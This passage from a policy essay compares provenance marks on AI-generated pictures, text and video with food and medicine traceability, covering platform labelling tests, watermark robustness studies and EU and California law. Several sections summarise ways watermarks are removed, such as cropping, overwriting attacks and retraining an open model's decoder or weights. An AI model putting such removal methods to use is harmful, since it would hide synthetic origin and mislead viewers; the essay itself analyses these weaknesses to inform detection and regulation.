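Earlier copies are more useful for exposing a false history. If a fingerprint search shows that a picture captioned as this morning's flood was already online in 2019, the caption is false, even if the photograph is genuine. AmerisourceBergen's sales data similarly exposed false papers by contradicting the history they gave for the goods.

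### Checks that do not rely on the mark

The DNA test exposed the horsemeat fraud because it examined the meat rather than the label. By contrast, Katz writes that no technology can reliably prove from the image alone whether a picture is real or synthetic. A depth check comes closest, but the camera has to make it when it takes the picture, so it can't help with a picture from a stranger.

News organizations rely on context instead. They can ask the photographer for the original file and the frames before and after it, compare the scene with maps and weather records, and look for other people's pictures of the same event. Faking one photograph is much easier than faking a consistent set that seems to come from several unconnected witnesses.

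People can also use context to correct a detector. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector labeled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the politicians denied it. The denials were weak evidence by themselves, since someone who had posted a fake might also deny it, but they gave the fact-checkers a reason to question the detector. Google updated it after the investigation.

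These checks take time, so nobody can apply them to every picture. Food inspectors solve this problem by sampling, and a news agency could do the same. If it thoroughly investigated a random 5% of the photographs it buys, a contributor who sold it 20 fakes would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once.

Sampling would also suit devices that sign pictures. Outsiders found the flaws in the Nikon and the Pixel by trying to make them sign fakes. A conformance program could pay testers to attack approved products regularly, much as inspectors buy burgers from shops to test. The program would still need a fast way to revoke certificates, and verification tools that check for revocations by default.

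Random checks are much weaker against a single hoax. A contributor who sells the agency one fake has only a 5% chance of being caught, and one picture can be enough to move a market. Editors would therefore have to fully check the pictures that would do the most harm if they were false.

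## Marks that are removed or lost

An AI output can lose its mark without anyone meaning to remove it, whereas forging a mark requires obtaining a signature. Food and drug products lose their marks too, and the law has ways of dealing with that.

### Boxes without their numbers

Medicines often cost less in one EU country than in another, so traders buy them there and resell them where prices are higher. A box from Spain needs German text and a German leaflet before it can go on sale in Germany, and changing the packaging may cover the serial number or break the seal. EU law allows this only if the trader has a manufacturing licence. The trader must check the old number and seal, decommission the number, and add a new number and seal that work as well as the originals. The trader also tells the central repository which old batches went into the new one, so a recall of the Spanish batch still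 reaches the German boxes.

The check has to come first. Otherwise a fake could pick up a fresh, valid number during repackaging and pass every later scan.

Food loses its lot code in more routine ways, such as when a shop worker tips a case of cucumbers into a bin and throws away the cardboard. Under the US Food Traceability Rule, the lot can still be traced because the code is in the firm's records. But if the shop opens a case every day and some cucumbers stay in the bin for three days, a customer's cucumber could have come from any of three cases. A repacker who mixes lots creates the same problem on a larger scale.

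A patient who throws away a medicine box loses the serial number, but by then it is usually no longer needed because the pharmacist has already decommissioned it. In the EU, the strips inside still show the batch number in case of a recall.

A medicine pack that is missing its identifying number generally can't be sold. With some exceptions, US law treats a prescription medicine without this number as misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. In the EU, a pharmacist would have no code to scan before dispensing it. These rules place little burden on honest firms because nearly every genuine pack has a number.

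Applying the same rule to pictures would ban most genuine photographs, which have never had a provenance mark. Posting a picture also requires no licence, and there is no equivalent of a pharmacist to refuse it. Lawmakers can restrict the removal of marks and ask platforms to preserve them, but they can't reasonably outlaw unmarked pictures.

### Losing a mark by accident

The Decoder, a technology news site, tested a video from OpenAI's Sora generator. The file kept its Content Credentials when the reporter used Sora's download button, but lost them when the reporter saved the same video through the browser's menu. Someone could easily remove the credentials this way without knowing they existed.

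Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots as ways for a file to lose its metadata. Claude's text watermark survives copying and pasting but may not survive heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation. Someone could therefore remove it without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by translating an answer for a relative.

Deliberate removal can produce the same unmarked file as accidental loss, so a checker can't tell which happened. The difference still matters when interpreting survival rates. Suppose an AI service generates 1,000 marked pictures, ten of which are hoaxes. Accidents remove the marks from 30% of the 990 harmless pictures, and the hoaxers remove all ten of theirs. About 69% of the 1,000 marks survive, but none of them are on the hoaxes.

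Uploading is probably the most important cause of accidental loss, because most pictures need a platform to reach a large audience.

### What platforms do with marked files

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with default settings. None kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of these platforms, are on the steering committee of the coalition behind the Content Credentials standard.

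Indicator, a publication about online deception, later ran a larger test, publishing 516 AI-generated posts over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. In September 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with 17 files from ten AI tools.

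| Test | Uploads | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform of eight |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | From 14% of images on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 61%, from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

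The tests used different files and platforms, so the table can't show a precise trend, but Instagram seems to have improved. In March it labelled 15 of 105 images from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September it labelled every file from those three companies that the researchers uploaded.

Many of the failures happened while the mark was still in the file. Fifteen of the 17 files in the September test carried a machine-readable signal that the researchers could detect. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA metadata, but neither labelled OpenAI's files, which had both metadata and a watermark.

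Incompatible formats explain some of these misses. According to IPTC (2026), Meta's AI tool recorded the AI origin in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google recorded it in C2PA manifests and used different versions of that standard. In March, Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata and LinkedIn only the C2PA manifests. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version of C2PA. A pharmacy scanner would have similar trouble if each manufacturer arranged its bar code differently.

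Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to check which of the original signals remained. Most were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers could read. This supports the EU code's requirement for a watermark as well as metadata. But a surviving watermark helps viewers only if the platform reads it or they run the file through the right checker.

TikTok was the only platform that consistently put its own AI signal into the files it had labelled. This resembles how the trader checks the old mark on a medicine box and replaces it with a new one. It may also be the most practical solution for pictures and videos. Compressing a video breaks its match with the original manifest, so the platform, like an editing program, has to check that manifest before adding its own.

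### Deepfakes already in circulation

Files that researchers upload with their marks intact are easier to label than most deceptive files. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among 400 posts found with keywords such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, and only 14 of these had a platform label. Deepfakes across the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

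The study can't show why the other 29 had no label. Some creators may have stripped the marks, some may have used tools that never added any, and some platforms may have failed to read marks that were there. The researchers also probably missed the most convincing fakes, since they found no clear visual signs of AI in five posts that carried a platform's AI label, even after a long look.

Creators have a reason to avoid labels even when they don't intend to deceive. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people engaged less with content labelled as AI.

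Platforms can look for AI content without marks. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and the share of posts with labels rose sharply for uploads from July onward. YouTube lets creators remove a label based on this system, but not one based on more reliable signals. That seems sensible, since detection based on a video's appearance will sometimes wrongly flag an honest creator's work.

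### How much editing a watermark survives

*SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on its watermark, compares a version of SynthID with seven competing methods. The researchers applied 30 ordinary edits to 10,000 photographs, first at random strengths and then at the harshest setting for each edit. They set each detector to wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000 under the harshest edits. The table shows the share of marked pictures that each of four detectors found.

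| Watermark | Random strength | Harshest strength | Harshest spatial edits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | 99.98% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| WAM | 91% | 83% | 76% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89% | 77% | 52% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 16% |

Spatial edits, such as cropping and rotation, shift the contents of a picture. They can defeat a detector even when much of the watermark remains, because the detector may look for each part of the pattern in the wrong place.

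Making a watermark more visible can make it stronger, so the researchers also asked people to look for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. StegaStamp added the most visible flaws and SynthID the fewest. The results are impressive for SynthID, but Google tested its own product and chose the edits. Everyday edits can still make detection fail. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Google's detector failed to recognize a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

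Meta's watermark did much worse in an independent test. In July 2026, Reuters generated 40 images with Meta's Muse Image, and Meta's detector recognized all of them. After Reuters cropped the images to between a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 22 of them (55%), according to GDN Online. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

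*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) shows that image watermarks can respond differently to compression and cropping. The best-scoring watermark, PixelSeal, kept 98.8% of its bits through ordinary JPEG compression. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two pictures match, was 48 decibels, which usually means that people can't see the difference. But when the researchers cropped pictures to a quarter of their area, two other watermarks, TrustMark and Video Seal, fell to about 50% of bits correct, no better than random guessing.

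A company's public checker may also perform worse than its watermark does in a laboratory. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for detection tools from 13 AI companies and found none from seven. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognized every test image from its own generator.

Provenance information can sometimes be recovered after a mark is removed or damaged. Young and colleagues suggest putting a pointer to the Content Credentials in the watermark, so that a checker can find a stored copy of the record if an upload strips the metadata. The printed serial number on a medicine pack does a similar job when the bar code is damaged. Both methods depend on a database that someone has to maintain.

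### When someone attacks the watermark

Ordinary edits damage a watermark by accident, and an attacker can keep trying to remove it until it is gone. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, treats resistance to compression, to editing and to regeneration by another AI model as separate properties, and a high score on one is weak evidence about the others.

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a proof that perfectly undetectable watermarks require a secret key. It concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who fully understands the system. This leaves open whether a secret system could resist outsiders in practice.

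*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes a 2024 contest in which entrants had to remove watermarks from pictures without spoiling them, in some cases without knowing the watermarking method. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes the entry that came fifth out of 65, which removed the StegaStamp watermark from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. When Google's researchers added noise to pictures marked with StegaStamp, they still found the watermark in every one.

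*MarkNull* (2026) tested attacks on 20 AI-generated pictures carrying SynthID, a commercial watermark, and used Google's Gemini to check for the mark. It describes a "catastrophic failure" under the stronger attacks and reports a 100% success rate against watermarks that, like SynthID, are added after generation. The sample is small, but if the attacks succeeded on all 20 pictures, a true success rate below 86% would be unlikely.

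The attack did change the pictures, leaving them with a PSNR of about 25 decibels, meaning roughly 200 times the squared error that PixelSeal introduced. They scored 0.80 on a second measure of similarity, where 1 means identical. A careful viewer might notice the changes by comparing the two versions side by side, but a hoaxer's audience can't do this because it never sees the original.

These results suggest that a secret watermark will not stop people who are determined to deceive. Google's paper says that training a watermark to withstand worst-case attacks "remains largely unsolved", and the stated goal is to make attacks as difficult as possible. Such a watermark is still useful because many people who spread synthetic pictures will never attack it, and a platform could label their posts automatically.

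### Rules against stripping

Starting January 1, 2027, California's 2025 law AB 853 will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data or digital signatures from content, as far as technically feasible. It covers social networks, file-sharing services, search engines, and messaging services that let a user send something to more than 100 people at once. The provision about personal provenance data, described earlier, allows the removal of details that could identify a user.

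Platforms could rely on the words "knowingly" and "technically feasible" as defences, but neither defence looks very strong for a company that routinely deletes all metadata. Journalists have publicized the problem since 2025, and TikTok already attaches AI signals to processed files. A platform could more plausibly argue that there is no point in keeping an original signature after compression has broken it. The law would be clearer if it explicitly allowed a platform to check the old record and replace it with an equivalent one, as EU law does for medicine boxes.

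The ban also protects only data that follows widely adopted specifications. C2PA metadata should qualify, but a company's private watermark may not. California's separate ban on deleting watermarks may help, but it would be hard to enforce against an anonymous hoaxer.

The EU code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, is weaker on platforms: it only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata. It is stricter about AI tools. If a user uploads a signed photo for editing, the tool must keep the photo's existing metadata where feasible, except for legitimate changes. Signatories must also prohibit deliberate tampering in their terms of use, and may not offer tools whose purpose is to defeat the marks. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough.

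The code also requires marks to withstand typical processing, including screenshots, cropping, and printing and scanning. Companies must assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal. However, the code sets no numerical threshold, and the usual exception for technical feasibility applies. Google's results could help regulators judge claims under that exception. If SynthID can survive heavy but ordinary edits, a rival whose mark disappears after a simple crop will find it harder to argue that nothing better is possible.

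Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, and the European Commission's election guidelines recommend that labels remain when users reshare content. Platforms can choose other measures, so stripping metadata does not by itself break this law.

For files stripped of their marks, the code offers forensic detection as its one optional fallback. This technique looks for traces that a generator leaves in its output. The code's drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements.

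### What people read into a missing label

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found an implied truth effect for false claims beside human-made images. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other work suggesting that misleading AI content also becomes more believable when it has no label. That is more worrying for platforms that miss many deepfakes, because the missing label makes the fakes they miss more believable.

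A 2020 study of fact-checking labels on news headlines by Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand suggests a remedy. The implied truth effect disappeared when the researchers marked some true headlines as verified as well as putting warnings on some false ones. If pictures work the same way, labels on genuine photographs could make the AI labels less misleading. Unlike the marks on verified headlines, however, a camera signature covers only how a picture was made, not whether a claim about it is true.

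A missing label should reassure viewers only slightly. Of the 400 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with risk-related keywords, about 11% were deepfakes. If 9% of those posts had an AI label, as in the larger collection, roughly 364 had none, including 29 deepfakes. A missing label would then have lowered the chance that a post was a deepfake from about 11% to about 8%, which is far from proof that the post was real.

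### How many real pictures need a signature

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring people from stripping metadata would require treating its absence as a reason for suspicion.

Suppose 10,000 pictures that look like photographs reach viewers, and 1,000 are AI fakes. Of the fakes, 400 still carry an AI label, 600 have no mark, and none has a camera signature. A missing mark is then stronger evidence of a fake when more of the 9,000 genuine photographs arrive with a valid signature.

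| Genuine photographs with a signature | Genuine photographs without one | Unmarked fakes | Chance that an unmarked picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,000 | 600 | 6% |
| 5% | 8,550 | 600 | 7% |
| 40% | 5,400 | 600 | 10% |
| 90% | 900 | 600 | 40% |
| 95% | 450 | 600 | 57% |
| 99% | 90 | 600 | 87% |

The chance that a picture is fake is 10% before anyone checks it for a mark. A missing mark lowers that chance if fewer than 40% of genuine photographs have a signature, and raises it if more than 40% do.

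Signatures must also stay attached until the picture reaches the viewer. If 95% of cameras sign their pictures but platforms strip half of the signatures, only 47.5% of genuine photographs arrive with one. Stripping lowers the chance that an unmarked picture is fake from 57% to 11%, almost the same as before the check. California's ban on stripping could therefore matter more for camera signatures than for AI labels, which a deceiver can remove before uploading.

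Even with 95% of signatures intact, 450 of the 1,050 unmarked pictures would be genuine. A platform that blocked them all would silence many people with old phones, as well as photographers who had removed their signatures for their own safety.

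## Producers outside the system

If an AI generator never marks its output, someone who wants to deceive people about the output's origin has no mark to remove. Some food and drug producers also operate outside the traceability system, either because the law exempts them or because they ignore it.

### Farm stands and small shops

The FDA's Food Traceability Rule fully exempts produce farms that sell no more than $25,000 of produce a year on average, egg farms with fewer than 3,000 hens, and shops and restaurants that sell no more than $250,000 of food. A farm of any size is exempt when it sells its own food directly to consumers. If a shop buys a listed food from the farm that grew it, the shop only has to keep a record of the farm's name and address for 180 days. EU food law has no similar exemption based on size, but it doesn't cover food that people grow or prepare for their own households.

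These exemptions do little to hinder investigators. A farm with $25,000 in annual sales can sell 50,000 cucumbers at 50 cents each, which limits how many people it can make ill. A customer who falls ill after visiting a farm stand can usually name the farm, so a lot code would add almost nothing.

Food from an exempt farm can also enter the system later. If a wholesaler buys cucumbers without a lot code from an exempt farm, the wholesaler has to assign one. This works because the wholesaler can see that they are cucumbers. A social network can't do the same for an unmarked picture because it doesn't know whether the picture is synthetic.

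### Medicines from unlicensed sellers

Drug law is stricter than food law. It requires makers and sellers of every size to be licensed or registered, so most of those outside the system are breaking the law.

The World Health Organization's 2017 review combined 100 studies that tested more than 48,000 samples of medicine. About 10.5% of the samples from low- and middle-income countries were substandard or falsified, and the organization estimated that these countries spent about $30 billion a year on such products. The 10.5% figure is rough because many studies did not sample at random. It also includes badly made medicines, which serialization does not address.

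Illegal websites bring the problem to richer countries. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) has found that about 95% of the online pharmacies it reviews break the law or fall short of its safety standards. This is a share of websites, not of sales, and one large legal pharmacy may sell more medicine than a thousand illegal ones. In an operation that INTERPOL coordinated from December 2024 to May 2025, authorities in 90 countries seized about 50 million doses of illicit medicine and shut down some 13,000 websites, social media pages, channels and bots. Illicit medicine includes genuine medicine sold illegally, so not all of those doses were fake.

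Suppose people in one country buy a million packs of medicine a year. Pharmacies sell 950,000 of them, including ten fakes, and illegal websites sell the other 50,000, including 5,000 fakes. If the country introduces serialization and pharmacists then catch nine of their ten fakes, the number of fakes reaching patients falls by about 0.2%, from 5,010 to 5,001. But a pharmacy customer's risk of getting a fake falls from one in 95,000 to one in 950,000.

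Serialization therefore gives good protection to people who buy inside the licensed chain but none to anyone else. It could do harm if its cost raised prices. In this example, if higher prices pushed just 100 pharmacy purchases to the illegal websites, patients would receive about ten more fakes, which would cancel out the nine that pharmacists caught.

A careful patient can stay within the traced supply chain by using a licensed pharmacy, and the EU has a common logo that links legal online pharmacies to an official register. Someone scrolling through a social network can't make a similar choice, because photographs, marked AI pictures and pictures from unmarked generators all appear in the same feed.

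### Why open-weight generators are harder to control

A counterfeiter has to ship every box, and each delivery gives customs another chance to find something, but someone using an open-weight image generator only has to download it once. They can then make as many pictures as they like offline, paying only for electricity. They can also modify the generator and give the new version to anyone.

Nobody can recall a published AI model once other people have copied it. In August 2024 Runway, a company that had helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its official copy from the hosting site Hugging Face. The generator stayed in use because other people had copies and uploaded them again. Contaminated food that a recall misses is eventually eaten or thrown away, but a model file can be copied and used indefinitely.

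Removing a mark also takes much less work per person when people can share the result. Suppose an expert spends 20 hours retraining a generator so that it stops marking pictures, and 10,000 people download the new version. That is about seven seconds of work per user, and none of them needs to know how it was done. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, a deceiver has to remove the mark from each picture.

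### Watermarks inside the weights

The simplest way to watermark a picture is to add a separate step after the generator. This gives almost no protection in open software. Stable Diffusion's first release had such a step, and *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez et al., 2023) points out that users could turn it off by deleting one line of code.

Fernandez and colleagues instead put the watermark into the model itself. Generators like Stable Diffusion first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a part called the decoder then turns into pixels. They retrained the decoder so that every picture it produced contained the same 48-bit pattern, which left no separate watermarking step to delete. When they cropped the pictures to a tenth of their area, their detector still recognized more than 90% of them, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million.

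But a user who has the decoder can retrain it. In *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), Hu and colleagues removed the watermark this way while keeping the images' visual quality. If an unmarked version of the decoder is already public, a user may only need to replace one file.

Text models have the same weakness. The green-token method described earlier changes how software picks each word, and a user who runs the model at home controls that software, so the watermark has to be in the weights instead. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing ways of doing this against changes that users routinely make, including further training, merging two models, and quantization, which rounds the weights so that the model fits on a smaller computer. They concluded that the methods were not durable. Even an honest user could lose the watermark just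 by getting a model to run on a laptop.

*MarkTune* (2025), a later method, did better. It builds on a watermark that adds a small secret pattern of changes to a model's weights, and a detector checks whether a text is of the kind those changes make more likely. MarkTune trains the model to strengthen this signal while preserving the quality of its writing. In its tests, the mark withstood paraphrasing and some further training. This is encouraging for ordinary modifications, but it is weaker evidence about an opponent who knows the method and can keep training the model until the mark is gone.

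With signed metadata, the problem is different: a skilled user can probably extract the private key when the software runs on their computer. The key is more useful for discrediting a real photograph, by signing it as AI-generated, than for hiding that a picture is synthetic, since anyone can do that by leaving the picture unsigned.

A watermark built into a model's weights is still worth having as a default, because many people will download the standard version and never change it, so their pictures will carry the mark.

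### How much harm comes from open models

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of harmful synthetic media that comes from open-weight generators. An unmarked deepfake rarely shows which tool made it or whether someone removed a mark.

The best evidence concerns sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported in 2023 that offenders were using open-source generators, which they could run offline without anyone noticing. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The download counts show demand, but not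 how many images people made or shared.

Most people who misuse these models probably don't run them at home. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) says that people exploited open-source models to make sexual deepfakes cheaper and more accessible, which led to websites and apps where a user only has to upload a photograph. It cites a lawsuit's claim that people visited such sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024. The committee doesn't say how many of the sites used open models.

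Large-scale abuse does not require open weights. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, a hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days around the start of 2026. However, xAI could change Grok for all its users at once, which nobody can do for a model that people have already downloaded.

Marking would not prevent much of this harm in any case. Pupils who share a fake nude picture of a classmate often know that it is fake, and a label saying so does little for the victim. Marks matter more for hoaxes and fraud, which depend on people believing the picture, but there is much less evidence on open-weight tools in those cases.

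### What the EU requires of open-source developers

The AI Act exempts some open-source systems from its other rules, but not from the duty to mark output. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty covers complete AI systems but not components such as models, tools or datasets. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that the final guidelines made this distinction sharper than the draft had.

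A model becomes a system when someone combines it with other parts, such as a user interface, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. So a developer who publishes only an image model's weights doesn't have to make the model mark its output. A second developer who adds a simple interface and offers the resulting system to the public under their own name does have to mark its output, even if the system is free.

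Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's generator, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. A start-up that does this must mark the pictures its system makes, even though it got the generator from somebody else. The original provider stays responsible for the original system.

This is a sensible way to reach the businesses that build apps on open models, and those apps are what most people use. But the weights can still circulate without a mark, and someone with modest skills can build an interface for them at home. The European Commission, like the code of practice, only encourages model developers to build marking in.

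Under the guidelines, a foreign company that has not offered its generator in the EU does not fall under the marking rule merely because of incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorized use of its output there. Systems developed and used only for scientific research are also exempt, until someone uses them for another purpose.

Some open-source advocates find this arrangement acceptable. Maris (2026), in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*, questioned whether requiring open-source models to mark their output was feasible, but thought it enough that the requirement applies only when someone places a model on the market. Maris is a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software.

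The EU code (Bontcheva et al.) makes a narrow concession to open-source licences. Open-source developers can put a note in the documentation in place of the usual ban on tampering with marks, because a ban on removing part of the software could conflict with a licence that lets people modify it. But a signatory that offers a complete open-source generator still has to make it mark its output.

### How California treats licensees

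California was originally stricter with companies that license their generators to others. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required providers to include a contract term obliging licensees to keep the generator's ability to add disclosures. If a provider knew that a licensee had removed that ability, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the generator.

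SB 1000 replaced this procedure on September 30, 2026. Under the new text, which CalMatters published, a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has changed the generator so that it no longer complies must act as follows:

1. Within 72 hours, the provider either ends the licensee's right to use the generator or sends a notice of the violation.
2. A licensee that gets a notice has 96 hours to fix the generator or stop using and offering it, including any copies, and to tell the provider which it did.
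3. If the licensee does neither, or doesn't reply, the provider reports it to the state's attorney general.

A licensee that gets a notice could keep producing unmarked pictures for a week after the provider finds out. The law sets no deadline for the report to the attorney general.

The law is easier to apply to open-source software because it lets a developer either end the licence or send a notice. Some common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable as long as the user keeps to their terms, so a developer might have no right to end one. The developer can still send a notice, but only to licensees it can identify, which excludes anyone who downloaded the generator anonymously.

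SB 1000 also states that providers need not monitor or investigate what licensees do. This exemption is reasonable for open weights, because a provider can't monitor a generator that runs offline. But it applies equally to a company with ten large corporate customers, which could easily check a few of those customers' pictures each month. Such a company may prefer not to check, because its duties begin only when it knows of a problem.

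The authorized trading partner rule for American medicines gives a wholesaler a reason to check a buyer's licence before selling anything. The rule also has more force than a licence to use an AI generator. A pharmacy that loses its authorization needs new stock within days, while a licensee that loses its right to use a generator already has the whole product and can keep using it as long as nobody sues.

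### The million-user threshold

California's old threshold of a million monthly users resembled the exemption for small farms. A small farm's sales limit how much harm it can do, but one person using an obscure generator can make a picture that millions of people see.

The threshold was also hard to apply to downloaded models. A website's operator can count its visitors, but a developer can't tell how many people run a model offline or how many copies they have passed on. A model with a few thousand recorded downloads might have far more users, or almost none.

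Removing the threshold closed a gap, since a deceiver could have chosen a small service to avoid having pictures marked. But a student who puts a homemade image generator online now has the same basic duties as Google. SB 1000 softens this by letting providers use someone else's free checking tool and by requiring marks only as far as technically feasible. A higher limit on penalties for large companies, as in the EU, would have softened it further.

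### Duties for sites that host models

From January 1, 2027, California's AB 853 will also prohibit sites where people download generators from knowingly making available any that do not place the disclosures the law requires. The AI Act's marking and labelling duties apply only to providers and deployers, so a site that merely hosts other people's models has no equivalent duty in the EU.

| Who | EU | California |
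|---|---|---|
| Developer who publishes only a model's weights | No duty to mark | Probably has to make it mark, as far as feasible |
| Developer who publishes a complete open-source image generator | Has to make it mark | Has to make it mark, as far as feasible |
| Site that hosts other people's models | No duty to mark | From 2027, may not knowingly offer a generator that fails to mark |
| Person making pictures at home for fun | No duty to label them | No duty to label them |

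The first row includes "probably" because California, unlike the EU, does not distinguish between a model and a complete system. It defines a generative AI system simply as an AI that can generate synthetic content, and its definition of a hosting site also expressly mentions model weights.

AB 853 is loosely drafted. It defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but imposes the duty on a "GenAI system hosting platform", a term it doesn't define. A court would most likely treat the two as the same. The definition of a generator also includes text models, although the disclosure rules cover only images, video and audio. A very literal reading could therefore bar a site from offering any text model, but the more sensible reading is that a text model has no disclosures to place.

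The penalty is a bigger weakness. AI providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices face a $5,000 penalty for each day of a violation, but the law leaves hosting sites off that list, and SB 1000 did not add them. A site that offered one unmarked generator all year might therefore owe only $5,000. A court could instead count each download as a violation, which would make the penalty for 10,000 downloads $50 million. A very large hosting site might also count as a file-sharing platform, which would bring it under the daily rule. Legislators should have settled how the penalty applies to hosting sites, because a site can't sensibly decide how much to spend on checking without knowing roughly how much it could owe.

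The word "knowingly" further reduces the incentive to check. Testing is fairly easy, since a site could run each generator and look for a disclosure in the result. Testing 100,000 image generators for two minutes each would take about 33 hours on 100 computers. But a site that runs the tests can no longer plead ignorance about the generators that fail. A better rule would require large sites to test the generators that people download most, and would treat a credible complaint about any other generator as knowledge that it fails.

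### Whether control at hosting sites is worthwhile

Hosting sites are the closest thing open models have to a pharmacy counter. Only a few are big, and most users go to those because they are convenient. If the popular sites offered only generators that mark their output, people who don't care either way would end up marking their pictures.

One reasonable objection is that open-source licences exist to let people change software and pass it on, and a site that refuses modified copies restricts that freedom in practice even if the licence doesn't. Another is that researchers need unmarked models to study how watermarks fail. The EU exempts systems used only for research, but California's hosting rule has no such exception. Small developers might also find that a cautious site removes their work because checking it isn't worth the expense.

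The rule may also miss some of the most harmful files. Many of the variants that imitate a real person are small add-ons that change how a larger generator behaves. An add-on can't generate anything alone, so a site could argue that add-ons are not generators. The larger generator might normally mark its pictures, but someone could run it with the add-on in software that leaves the mark out.

Producers can also easily move elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. According to the technology news site 404 Media, users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. A site can also block visitors from California, but they can get around the block with software that hides their location. People can also share files directly, without using a site.

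Illegal pharmacies also move to new websites when authorities close their old ones, but they still have to find new customers and ship more pills. Someone who has already downloaded a model that doesn't mark its outputs can keep using it after the hosting site removes it. Hosting rules therefore work best on new models, before many people have copies.

A hosting duty seems worth having if it comes with a research exception and a clear penalty. Suppose 10,000 people would download an unmarked generator from a popular site, and 8,000 of them would settle for a marked one if the site stopped offering the unmarked one. Platforms could then automatically label most of the pictures those 8,000 people make. The other 2,000 would find an unmarked copy elsewhere, and they would probably include nearly everyone who wanted it to deceive people.
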